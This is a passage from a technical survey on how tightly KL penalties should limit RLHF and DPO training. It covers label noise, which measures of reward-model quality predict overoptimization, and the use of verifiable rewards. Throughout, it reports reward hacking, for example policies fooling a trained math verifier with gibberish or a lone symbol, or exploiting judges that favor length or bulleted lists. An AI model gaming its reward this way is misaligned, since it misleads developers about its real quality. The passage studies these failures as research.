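| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

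At each method's best setting, the difference between them is well within the error. χPO kept the policy much closer to its starting point at the same λ, so these rows don't compare the methods at equal KL. χPO clearly protects a developer who chooses too small a λ or trains for too long.

The theory also gives a rule for λ. Let ε be the typical error of the fitted reward differences on the initial policy's responses, and C the coverage of the policy that χPO is competing with. Up to factors that depend on the range of rewards, the shortfall in gold reward is at most a constant times

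ε√C + λC + ε²/λ.

The second term comes from holding the policy back too much, and the third from trusting a wrong reward. They balance at λ = ε/√C, the same rule as for InferenceTimePessimism. Since ε shrinks as 1/√n, λ can be ten times smaller with a hundred times as many comparisons.

### Does label noise call for a larger λ?

If a less reliable proxy should have a smaller KL budget, noisier preferences should require a larger λ. The χPO rule and a bound in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) both support this, provided that noise makes the fitted reward less accurate. In that bound, the loss from reward error is proportional to the squared error divided by λ, so λ must quadruple to keep the bound fixed when the error doubles.

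But label noise can also be an argument for a smaller λ. *ROPO* (2024) proves that if a share η of labels is wrong at random, DPO's best fit changes a true preference probability P to P + (1 − 2P)η. With 20% wrong labels, a two-point reward gap shrinks to 0.99 points and a one-point gap to 0.57. The policy therefore moves less at the same λ, as it does with a separate reward model. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, makes the related point that the coefficient in the DPO loss is λ divided by the labellers' noise scale. If that scale doubles, the coefficient has to halve just to keep the policy the same.

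These arguments are compatible. The second assumes unlimited data and uses a smaller coefficient to restore the KL lost to noise, so it doesn't imply that K* has grown. With limited data, the policy also learns false preferences from wrong labels, and a larger λ limits this effect. Which effect matters more is an empirical question.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, directly tested whether the best KL budget tracks proxy quality. They trained a 770M policy with DPO on labels from an 11B gold model, after adding controlled amounts of noise. Up to 30% noise, each extra ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Beyond 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Raising the KL penalty weight, λ, generally didn't help, and for summaries it sometimes hurt, possibly because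 their usual λ of 0.5 was already large and noise was already keeping the policy close to its starting point.

In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that KL grew more slowly when they flipped 10% or 30% of the labels, as the ROPO theorem would suggest. With 40% flipped, lowering λ did not bring performance back to the level of a model trained on the original labels.

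In the same paper, the researchers added poor responses to the supervised training data but left the preference pairs unchanged, and the best λ fell as the share of poor responses rose. This result is sometimes cited to claim that noise calls for a smaller λ, but it concerns noise in the initial policy. A policy with a worse starting point has more to gain by moving away from it, so the result is not evidence against a tighter limit for a worse proxy.

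Wu and colleagues propose Dr. DPO, a distributionally robust version of DPO, to handle flipped labels. It gives less weight to pairs that are implausible under the current policy, since those are more likely to be mislabelled. On dialogue with 40% of labels flipped, it had a win rate of 61.7%, compared with 49.0% for DPO. Both used λ = 0.1 and ended at nearly the same KL (7.96 and 8.32). Handling the noise therefore improved the policy without a different KL limit, much as SignCert-PO did for reinforcement learning. However, Dr. DPO did better with 40% of labels flipped than with the original labels (56.7%), so the exact size of the gain may not be reliable.

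The clearest case for a larger λ comes from *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), in which a model judged its own answers to create preference pairs. With the common setting λ = 0.1, the trained model solved 5.06% of problems on the first attempt. The best configuration, with λ = 5, reached 13.56%, though ordinary supervised training did better. The paper suggests that such a large λ was probably needed because the self-judgements were noisy. This is plausible, but the paper did not include a comparison with clean labels.

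### Setting λ by the type of pair

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) vary λ (which they write as β) with what they call data quality. They compared ordinary dialogue pairs, whose two responses are fairly close in quality, with pairs in which a model's response replaced the rejected one, which widened the gap. On the close pairs, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced a 1.4B model's win rate from 42% to 33%. Raising λ helped on the pairs with the wider gap.

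The method therefore increases λ for batches where the policy's implicit rewards for the two responses are far apart, and decreases it where they are close. It also filters out unusual pairs. Together these changes raised a 2.8B model's win rate from 51.5% to 57.1%, and varying λ alone accounted for 3.7 points of that gain.

The paper reports that the closest pairs are particularly prone to flipped labels, so a larger gap does not imply noisier labels, and the method may use its smallest λ where labels are least reliable. The method's success is evidence that easy pairs encourage overfitting, but it does not settle the effect of label noise.

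Later methods set λ separately for each preference pair. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) bases λ on how the model's preference for a pair responds to a small change in λ, while *SP^2DPO* (2026) argues for basing it on the pair's meaning and reliability. Neither approach implies that a noisier dataset needs a larger or smaller λ overall.

Other recent work changes the loss instead of λ. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains for the worst case over a set of possible preference models, to guard against a change in whose preferences count. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) assumes an adversary who flips a limited number of labels. With 20% of 6,000 pairs attacked, its two regularized methods stayed closer to the policy that clean labels would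 have produced than DPO did, even when the assumed number of flips was wrong. Simply trimming suspicious pairs usually increased the distance. The experiment measured distance as KL from the clean-label policy, so a small value means successful recovery but doesn't indicate how far a policy should move from its starting point.

### When a smaller λ gives a smaller KL

With DPO, the usual relation between λ and KL can reverse. Kruzhilov points out that λ multiplies the gradient of the DPO loss. At the start of training the gradient with respect to Δ has size λ/2, so a very small λ makes the updates tiny. If training effectively stops once the gradient falls below some threshold τ, the policy reaches

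Δ = (1/λ) log(λ/τ − 1),

and for λ below 2τ it never gets going. With τ = 0.0006, Δ is zero at λ = 0.0012, about 420 at λ = 0.002 and 275 at λ = 0.01.

Kruzhilov observed this pattern in a 4B Qwen3 model trained with plain gradient descent. KL per token was 0.83 at λ = 0.002 and 0.54 at λ = 0.01, but the policy barely moved at the smallest values of λ. Adaptive optimizers, which most developers use, partly hide the effect, and common settings such as λ = 0.1 are far above the range where the effect reversed the trend in this experiment. Still, two DPO runs can have nearly identical loss curves and differ several-fold in KL. If a study reports the best λ for clean and noisy labels but not the KL reached, we therefore can't tell which way K* moved.

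## Which measures of proxy quality predict the peak

To set a KL budget by proxy quality, a developer needs a measure that is available before optimization and predicts where gold reward will peak. Larger reward models, more comparisons and ensembles tend to improve a proxy, but they don't measure how good a particular proxy is. The usual candidate is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher.

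The three-response example shows that accuracy can be a poor guide to where gold reward peaks. The proxy that favors length correctly ranks 81% of pairs of different responses drawn from the initial policy, because it only gets B and C the wrong way round, yet gold reward peaks at 0.32 nats. A proxy that scored B highest, A second and C last would rank only 68% of pairs correctly, but gold reward would rise all the way to 1. This is because its only mistake is ranking A above C, and optimization makes both of those responses rare.

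### Validation loss and accuracy

Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with equal validation loss (the loss on comparisons held out of training) would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. They compared validation loss with the gold reward from best-of-n at n = 1,000 and found "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis.

That comparison covers a single KL, 5.9 nats, where two proxies can have the same gold reward but peak at different KLs. In the best-of-n formula, a proxy with α = 1 and β = 0.2 has a gold reward of 1.25 at 5.9 nats, and so does one with α = 0.8 and β = 0.118. The first peaks at 6.25 nats and the second at about 11.5.

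With independent normal noise, accuracy does determine how much of a proxy gain is real. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, wrote the relation as an integral and solved it numerically, but it also has a simple form:

real share of the gain = sin²[π × (accuracy − 0.5)].

The share is 21% when accuracy is 65%, half when it is 75%, and 90% when it is 90%. Gold reward never peaks in this model, so accuracy predicts the slope of the curve but not K*.

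Wen and colleagues then trained ten 8B reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model served as the gold model once, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold reward directly. The rank correlation between this ratio and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. The 90 pairs reuse the same ten models, so they amount to far fewer than 90 independent tests.

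Proxies of similar accuracy also produced differently shaped curves. Gold reward hardly fell at high KL when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when 15% of the gold model's training labels were flipped.

Eisenstein and colleagues held accuracy fixed more cleanly by using 25 reward models for each task and size that differed only in random seeds. The 3B models averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries and 69.2% on dialogue, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed as the model that chose a response rated it higher than models with different pretraining seeds did.

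The reward models disagreed more during reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell most when the KL penalty λ was small, and it was lower between models with different pretraining. All 25 models might still peak at a similar KL, each because of its own errors, but accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show what those errors are.

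Rafailov and colleagues compared win rates with the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward for direct preference methods. They found little or no relation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive one, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates. Within each model size, they found no discernible relation, and training loss did not predict win rate any better. The checkpoints also differed in KL, and win rate rises and then falls with KL, which weakens this evidence about proxies.

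A reward model can also be accurate for bad reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that write out their reasoning before picking a response. Their accuracy was nearly equal on three benchmarks, for example 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3. Reward rose steadily in training against either judge, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

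Gemini 3 Pro checked the judges' reasoning against reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons, such as preferring a bulleted list, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Training Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy to 75.5%, but also the share of correct verdicts that rested on unsound reasons, to 47%. A policy can exploit a judge's preference for bulleted lists even if that preference picked the right response in every test pair.

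### What benchmarks predict

Reward-model benchmarks are mostly collections of accuracy tests, and they work best when optimization is light. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on picking the correct response out of four. It also had each model choose the best of 16 responses on seven other tasks, which corresponds to a KL of about 1.8 nats. The correlation between the two average scores was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that models with higher benchmark scores produce larger best-of-n gains in code and mathematics.

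The relation mostly disappeared under PPO. Malik and colleagues trained an 8B policy with an average starting score of 54.1 against 17 of the reward models. The policy reached roughly 60 with every reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, about the level of a comparable DPO-trained model. Since they reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, these results approximate peak heights, which barely depended on benchmark score over that range.

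Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy started from different models, even for some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark. Training the reward model on prompts unlike those used in PPO also made results worse. Proxy quality evidently depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes as the final test of nine reward models. Each reward model labelled responses from Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each set of labels. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes. The reward models' pairwise accuracy on human preferences best predicted the results, with a correlation of 0.77. Counting only each reward model's weakest categories raised the correlation slightly, to 0.80,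 perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area.

A reward model's ability to rank whole language models had almost no predictive value. Size was not a reliable predictor either, since the 340B reward model produced the lowest-rated of the nine policies. There were only nine policies, and many had overlapping error margins, so small differences between predictors are weak evidence that one is better than another.

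Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to judge benchmarks by how well they predict overoptimization itself. They fitted the best-of-n formula to the gold and proxy curves up to n = 1,024 and defined

γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the gold curve).

A perfect proxy has γ = 0. For 14 reward models on mathematics problems, with final-answer correctness as the gold reward, γ was strongly related to results from best-of-64 and PPO. It explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results (r² > 0.7).

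Measuring γ for one reward model took more than 500,000 scored responses, so Kim and colleagues compared 16 benchmark designs to look for a test that needed fewer.

| Correct responses | Incorrect responses | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| one, written by a human | one, from an unaligned GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| one, rewritten by GPT-4o | one, from a random model | 0.82 |
| one, rewritten by GPT-4o | nine, from random models | 0.94 |
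| three, from random models | three, from random models | 0.94 |

The original RewardBench uses the first design. Its human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the GPT-4o rewrites averaged 407, so a reward model could separate correct solutions from incorrect ones by length or style. The designs that tracked γ most closely were not the best at predicting PPO results. One with an r² near 0.9 for γ reached 0.74 for PPO, while the best design for PPO exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using γ as a diagnostic and not as a target.

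γ is also not a measure of K*. If gold reward is d and proxy reward is 2d, where d is the square root of KL, then γ = 1 and gold reward never peaks. If gold reward is d(1 − 0.2d) and proxy reward is d, gold reward peaks at 6.25 nats, but γ up to n = 1,024 is only about 0.5.

### Correlation and the spread of scores

The correlation between proxy and gold reward under the initial policy determines the early gain and supports the cautious budget that Laidlaw and colleagues derived. It predicts final results hardly better than accuracy does. When Wen and colleagues used five responses per prompt, the rank correlation with PPO results was 0.69 for proxy-gold correlation and 0.67 for accuracy on the same responses. Computing proxy-gold correlation also requires a gold score for every response, which human comparisons don't provide.

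Accuracy and rank correlation ignore how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a small spread slows reinforcement learning. The time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the proxy's scores among the initial policy's responses to a prompt. Cutting V a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow to improve a policy if it gives nearly the same score to every likely response.

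The researchers tested this on a 2.8B policy, with another reward model as the gold standard. Five proxies differed in how much of their training data came from the initial policy. A sixth kept the gold model's ranking but moved the scores closer together. They put all the reward functions on a common scale, and the table shows four of them.

| Reward used for training | Score variance | Accuracy on the initial policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
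|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the initial policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained only on other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold ranking with squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the initial policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models and exclude the gold reward, and the model whose scores were deliberately compressed contributes to the negative correlation. In the first two passes, some proxies increased gold reward more than optimizing it directly did, but with longer training the gold reward they achieved levelled off sooner and could fall.

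The spread of a proxy's scores predicts how quickly the policy moves, but not K*, the KL at which gold reward peaks. Halving every score has the same effect on the exponentially reweighted policy as doubling λ, so the policy follows the same path and K* stays the same. A smaller spread does mean that each nat of KL takes more training steps. If the aim of the KL budget is to limit computation, a developer should therefore stop at a lower KL with a low-spread proxy, even if its ranking is perfect.

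*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) adds that some reward errors are harmless and some can help. In a simplified model of training, a wrong score has little effect if the response is very unlikely under the initial policy. If a mediocre response is much more likely than the best one, training on the true reward can get stuck on the mediocre response, and scoring it too low prevents this.

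Their guarantee about unlikely responses weakens quickly as training gets longer, and a policy needs long training to reach its peak. An error that is harmless early on could therefore still determine K*. Shang and colleagues also built versions of accuracy that weight errors by their likely harm. These usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but their correlation with those results could still be weak.

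### Accuracy on the optimized policy's own responses

Accuracy is much more informative when measured on the current policy's responses. In the three-response example, this accuracy falls to about 50% just as gold reward peaks.

| λ | KL (nats) | Mean gold reward | Accuracy on the current policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| initial policy | 0 | 0.36 | 81% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 66% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 49% |
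| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 21% |

Gold reward stops rising when its correlation with the proxy reaches zero among the policy's own responses. Proxy accuracy of 50% only approximately indicates zero correlation, because a few large errors can outweigh many correct judgements about small differences. ROUGE's early peak in the 2020 human judgements fits this pattern.

Testing on the initial policy's responses is a partial substitute. Razin and colleagues found that proxies with high accuracy on other models' responses but low accuracy on the initial policy's tended to cause overoptimization. Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent improvement from drawing the test responses from the initial policy. The quality of the responses mattered more. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test compared top-ranked responses with middling ones, and best-of-n results best when it compared middling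 responses with poor ones. PPO moves the policy further than best-of-n does, so it depends more on how accurately the proxy scores very good responses.

A developer can create such a test before training by collecting best-of-n winners at several values of n and asking people to compare them. With 400 labelled pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, just small enough to distinguish 55% from chance. But the test covers only the small KLs that best-of-n can reach.

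### What can set a budget in advance

| Measure | When a developer can know it | Use in setting a KL budget |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | Before training the proxy | Suggests how much to raise a budget that already works |
| Validation loss and accuracy | Before optimization | Rank proxies roughly, most reliably for small budgets |
| Correlation under the initial policy | Before optimization, with gold scores | Gives a cautious budget, not K* |
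| Spread of scores | Before optimization, without labels | Predicts training speed and therefore computation |
| γ | After a large best-of-n test with gold scores | Compares proxies over the KLs tested |
| Accuracy on the optimized policy's responses | During or after optimization | Shows whether the peak is near or past |

None of these studies plots K* against a measure of proxy quality while holding the policy and optimizer fixed. The measures available in advance can justify giving one proxy a larger KL budget than another, but they can't determine its size in nats. To set that number, a developer needs an earlier run with a similar policy and optimizer, or fresh labels during training. Aouad and colleagues' rule, which is based on the number of comparisons, also requires one of these.

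## What happens to KL limits when rewards can be checked

For some tasks, developers can avoid learned rewards. A rule can compare a final answer with the known one, unit tests can check code, and a proof checker can accept or reject a proof. In practice, these checkable rewards are the closest thing to an exact proxy. A KL limit should therefore matter much less here if the reason for it is that the proxy is unreliable, but not if the reason is the amount of computation required.

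### Repeated sampling with a checker that errs

The simplest way to use a checker is to sample many responses and have it select one. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a 6B verifier to predict whether a solution to a GSM8K problem reaches the correct final answer, then returned the highest-scoring of n solutions. Accuracy rose up to n = 400 and then began to fall, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. By the standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, n = 400 corresponds to 5.0 nats.

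Most of the experiments used only 100 samples (3.6 nats), because that captured most of the benefit with modest computation. In practice, then, computation set the KL limit. Proxy error set a higher limit, which the experiments rarely reached.

The verifier was still a learned model, although its training labels came from checked answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied a checker that only accepts or rejects solutions, using the unit tests from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The developer samples solutions until one passes. A much more thorough set of tests, HumanEval+, then shows whether that solution is correct.

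In their model of this process, 58% of tasks are easy for Llama 3.1 8B and 42% are hard. One attempt solves an easy task 87% of the time and a hard one 13% of the time. The unit tests pass every correct solution and 25% of the wrong ones.

The first attempt has a 56% chance of being correct (0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.13) and an 11% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. If it fails the tests, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. The second attempt is therefore correct 26% of the time and wrong but passing 19% of the time. By the third attempt, the figures are 15% and 21%, so a solution that passes at that point is more likely to be wrong than right.

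In the table, a correct solution is worth 1 and returning nothing is worth 0. The last three columns give the average value when a wrong solution is worth −0.5, −1 or −2.

| Attempts allowed | Correct solution returned | Wrong solution returned | Value, loss of 0.5 | Value, loss of 1 | Value, loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 0.504 | 0.449 | 0.339 |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 0.558 | 0.472 | 0.301 |
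| 3 | 67% | 21% | 0.567 | 0.461 | 0.251 |
| No limit | 72% | 28% | 0.574 | 0.432 | 0.149 |

Samples are free in this calculation, so computation can't be the reason to stop. Whether a finite number is best depends on how bad a wrong solution is compared with no solution. If it loses less than about 0.6, the developer should keep sampling until something passes. With a loss of 1 the best limit is two attempts, with a loss of 2 it is one, and above about 5 it's better not to try at all. (The paper's printed formula weights later attempts by the updated chance that a task is easy, where the original chance belongs. I used the original chance, which changes the values but not the best number of attempts.)

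The actual HumanEval samples gave similar results. When a wrong solution lost four times what a correct one gained, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested. When a wrong solution lost less, the best limit was much higher for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

This is a milder problem than overoptimization. The share of tasks with a correct solution never falls as the limit rises; it only stops growing. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for one task. If a sample is correct and accepted with probability a, and accepted at all with probability s, the chance of returning a correct solution from n samples is

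(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ].

The ceiling a/s is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. For the hard tasks above, it is 0.13/0.3475, or 37%. KL also has a ceiling. With unlimited attempts, the policy is the initial policy restricted to solutions that pass, so its KL is −log s, or 0.10 nats for the easy tasks and 1.06 for the hard ones.

Choosing the highest-scoring response has no such protection. Suppose half of all responses get a low score, and 30% of these are correct. Another 49% get a middling score, and 70% of these are correct. The remaining 1% get a top score because they exploit the scorer, and only 10% of these are correct. Accuracy is then 49% with one sample, 66% with five, 32% with 100 and 10% with 1,000. Iyengar proves that as the number of samples grows, accuracy under this kind of selection approaches the share of correct responses at the very top of the score range.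 The decline that Cobbe and colleagues reported after 400 samples fits this pattern.

Adding more checkers doesn't necessarily help, because checkers, like ensembles, can share errors. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote lowers the ceiling whenever it raises the ratio of wrong acceptances to right ones. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

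With a proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof, the ceiling on the solve rate is 100%, and the only reason to stop sampling is to save compute, though that reason can be a strong one. Llama 3 8B solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time, so ten tries per problem would solve 96% of problems if all were equally hard. Ten tries actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. After enough failures on a problem, another sample is unlikely to be worth the compute.

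### Training recipes that drop the penalty

In 2025 many developers stopped using a KL penalty when they trained models with rewards based on checked answers. Most of their recipes build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

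*DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained a 32B Qwen model on competition mathematics with λ = 0. It argues that the KL restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from where it started. This explains why a tight limit would get in the way, but not why removing it is safe. To avoid reward hacking, the recipe scores each answer 1 or −1 by rule instead of using a learned reward model. The team also rewrote the problems so that every answer is an integer, which reduces errors in reading the answers.

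Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the KL penalty keeps the policy in the region where the learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based checker removes the concern about leaving that region. Their version of GRPO, Dr. GRPO, therefore has no penalty either.

*UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, removes the KL penalty, citing *DAPO*. The Allen Institute for AI also trained *Olmo 3* (2025) without one. Its developers call this common practice and say that it allows freer updates and did not lead to overoptimization or instability. Some of the rewards for Olmo 3 came from a language-model judge, so the penalty has been dropped even in training where not all rewards can be checked.

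Later recipes copy earlier ones, so they are not independent tests. They also change many things at once. DAPO reached 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO, but the published breakdown lists gains from five other changes and has no row for the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues assumed λ = 0 throughout and did not compare it with other values. Still, the recipes show that training on checked answers can work well without a KL penalty.

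DAPO and Dr. GRPO may still have limited how far the policy moved, because both keep PPO's clipping, which restrains each update, and both train for a finite number of steps.

### How small is a small λ?

Some recipes keep a KL penalty but make it tiny. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used λ = 0.001 for R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone on rule-based rewards. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments with learned rewards, the best coefficients were between 0.01 and 0.1, which is 10 to 100 times as large.

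The comparison is unreliable because λ only has meaning relative to the scale of the rewards. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which changes that scale from one question to the next. If half the responses to a question are correct and the rewards are 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, so λ = 0.001 acts like 0.0005 on the original scale. If one response in 16 is correct, the same λ acts like 0.00024.

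Response length matters even more. For a reward of 0 or 1, the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/λ). At λ = 0.1, this raises a 1% success rate to 99.6%. This ideal policy has a KL divergence of less than 4.6 nats from the starting policy, so in theory even λ = 0.1 would hardly limit the success rate.

In real training, some of the KL comes from changes that don't affect the answer. If a response has 10,000 tokens and the policy moves by only 0.01 nats per token, the total is 100 nats. At λ = 0.1 the penalty would be 10, ten times the reward for a correct answer, while at λ = 0.001 it would be 0.1. DAPO allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens. Long reasoning is therefore a good reason to use a smaller λ even if the checker is no more reliable than a learned reward, and we can't tell from the published coefficients whether a small λ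 reflects long responses or a more reliable checker.

### Two meanings of saving computation

Liu and colleagues say that removing the penalty also saves memory and computation. To compute the penalty, developers have to keep a copy of the initial policy and run it on every response. A 32B model takes about 64 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format. Developers avoid this overhead when they stop measuring KL. The saving doesn't support the computation-cost rationale, because the overhead is the same whether the policy ends up at 1 nat or 100.

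In Ortega and Braun's theory, computation grows with KL. Removing the KL limit lets the policy move further, so training should require more computation. Developers who dropped the penalty mostly wanted the policy to move further, and they controlled computation directly through the number of training steps and the length of responses.

So the recipes are evidence that the KL penalty is not a practical way to save computation. They provide little evidence about whether computation matters to developers, who clearly do stop training at some point.

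### When only the reward changes

Better evidence comes from setups that use both kinds of reward. The final reinforcement-learning stage for DeepSeek-R1 ran for 1,700 steps, but the developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. They had found that more steps with a learned preference reward could lead to reward hacking. Saving computation is an unlikely reason for the limit, since a step with preference rewards doesn't obviously take more computation than a step without them. However, the developers limited the number of training steps, not the KL divergence, so the limit gives no value for K* in nats.

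*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) made a more direct comparison by training models on the same mathematics problems with different checkers. As a stand-in for the gold reward, GPT-4o judged responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. With a rule-based checker, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's score throughout. With a 1.5B verifier trained for this task, the two scores diverged after about 450 iterations, then GPT-4o's score fell steeply and training collapsed.

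That verifier had done very well on a fixed set of answers, but the policy learned to fool it with gibberish or with a single symbol in place of an answer. An untrained model used as the verifier did not have this problem, so training a checker to be more accurate on ordinary answers had made it easier to exploit. The proxy-reliability rationale predicts the difference between the rule and the trained verifier. Test-set accuracy would have predicted the opposite, a weakness also seen in earlier comparisons of reward models.

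Rule-based verifiers also make errors, mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained models with rule-based and model-based verifiers. When most answers were plain numbers, the choice of verifier made little difference, and average scores ranged from 28.67 to 30.45. When the answers were harder to check, a strong model-based verifier did better. Some answers are easier to check than others, so a developer who moves from integers to algebraic expressions may have to accept a learned proxy again.

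### Stability and variety

*ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, still used a KL penalty for stability when training a 1.5B model on checkable tasks for more than 2,000 steps. It argues that the recipes without a penalty mostly started from base models, which have had no instruction training and need to change a lot, whereas its own model could already write coherent reasoning. DAPO and Dr. GRPO did start from base models, but Olmo 3 did not, so the starting model can't fully explain why some recipes drop the penalty.

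ProRL also periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one. The measured KL then starts again from zero, so the penalty slows the policy's change without capping its total distance from the initial policy. ProRL's success is therefore evidence for limiting how fast the policy changes, more than for the existence of a best KL budget.

Comparing different values of λ in one setup is more informative than comparing recipes. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) compares values from 0.01 to 0.1, using checkable rewards for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Smaller values let the policy move further from its starting point, and policies that moved further usually had lower average scores across a broad set of benchmarks. The rewards covered only some of the skills in that average, and a rule that checks answers exactly can still leave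 out most of what the developer wants from the model.

A small KL penalty might help even when the reward is exact, because it breaks ties in favor of what the model could already do. With λ = 0, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, including one that has only one way of solving each problem and one that can no longer write French. With a very small λ above zero, the best policy is the initial policy restricted to correct answers, in their original proportions. This reason for a penalty has nothing to do with errors in the checker or with saving computation.

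The usual KL penalty only weakly preserves diversity. If the trained policy uses only one of ten equally likely correct solutions, KL rises by 2.3 nats, which adds a penalty of 0.0023 at λ = 0.001. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) keeps a divergence term with checkable rewards specifically to prevent this loss of diversity, but uses a different divergence. One option is the forward KL, which averages over the initial policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. It grows without limit as the trained policy's probability of producing a solution that the initial policy used approaches zero.

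### Forgetting as a third reason

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, connect KL with forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model learns a new task. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less, and the KL between the initial and trained policies, measured on the new task alone, predicted how much a model forgot. (Their KL is also the forward kind.)

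The reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that this kind of training learns from the policy's own responses, so among the many policies that solve the new task, it tends to reach one close to where it started. This might be why recipes with λ = 0 do less damage than expected. It also means a developer might want to limit KL even with a perfect checker and free computation.

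I think it is more useful to treat forgetting as separate from proxy error, because the two call for different remedies. Forgetting could be counted as proxy error, since a mathematics reward doesn't measure French, and a gold reward that covered everything the developer wants would fall as the model's French got worse. But a more accurate mathematics checker would not stop that decline, while mixing some French into the training data might solve the problem without any KL limit. If forgetting produces the peak, K* should barely move when the checker improves.

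KL predicted forgetting across training methods, but adding a KL penalty may not reduce forgetting by the same amount, because two policies at equal KL can have changed in quite different ways, as the comparisons between optimizers showed.

### A fall in accuracy below 0.01 nats

A rule-based reward can also be a poor proxy. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8B Qwen model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counts citations, legal jargon and words. A program computes all three counts exactly, but none depends on whether the answer is right. They used GRPO with λ = 0.02 and tested three early checkpoints on 84 questions.

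| Training step | Logged KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

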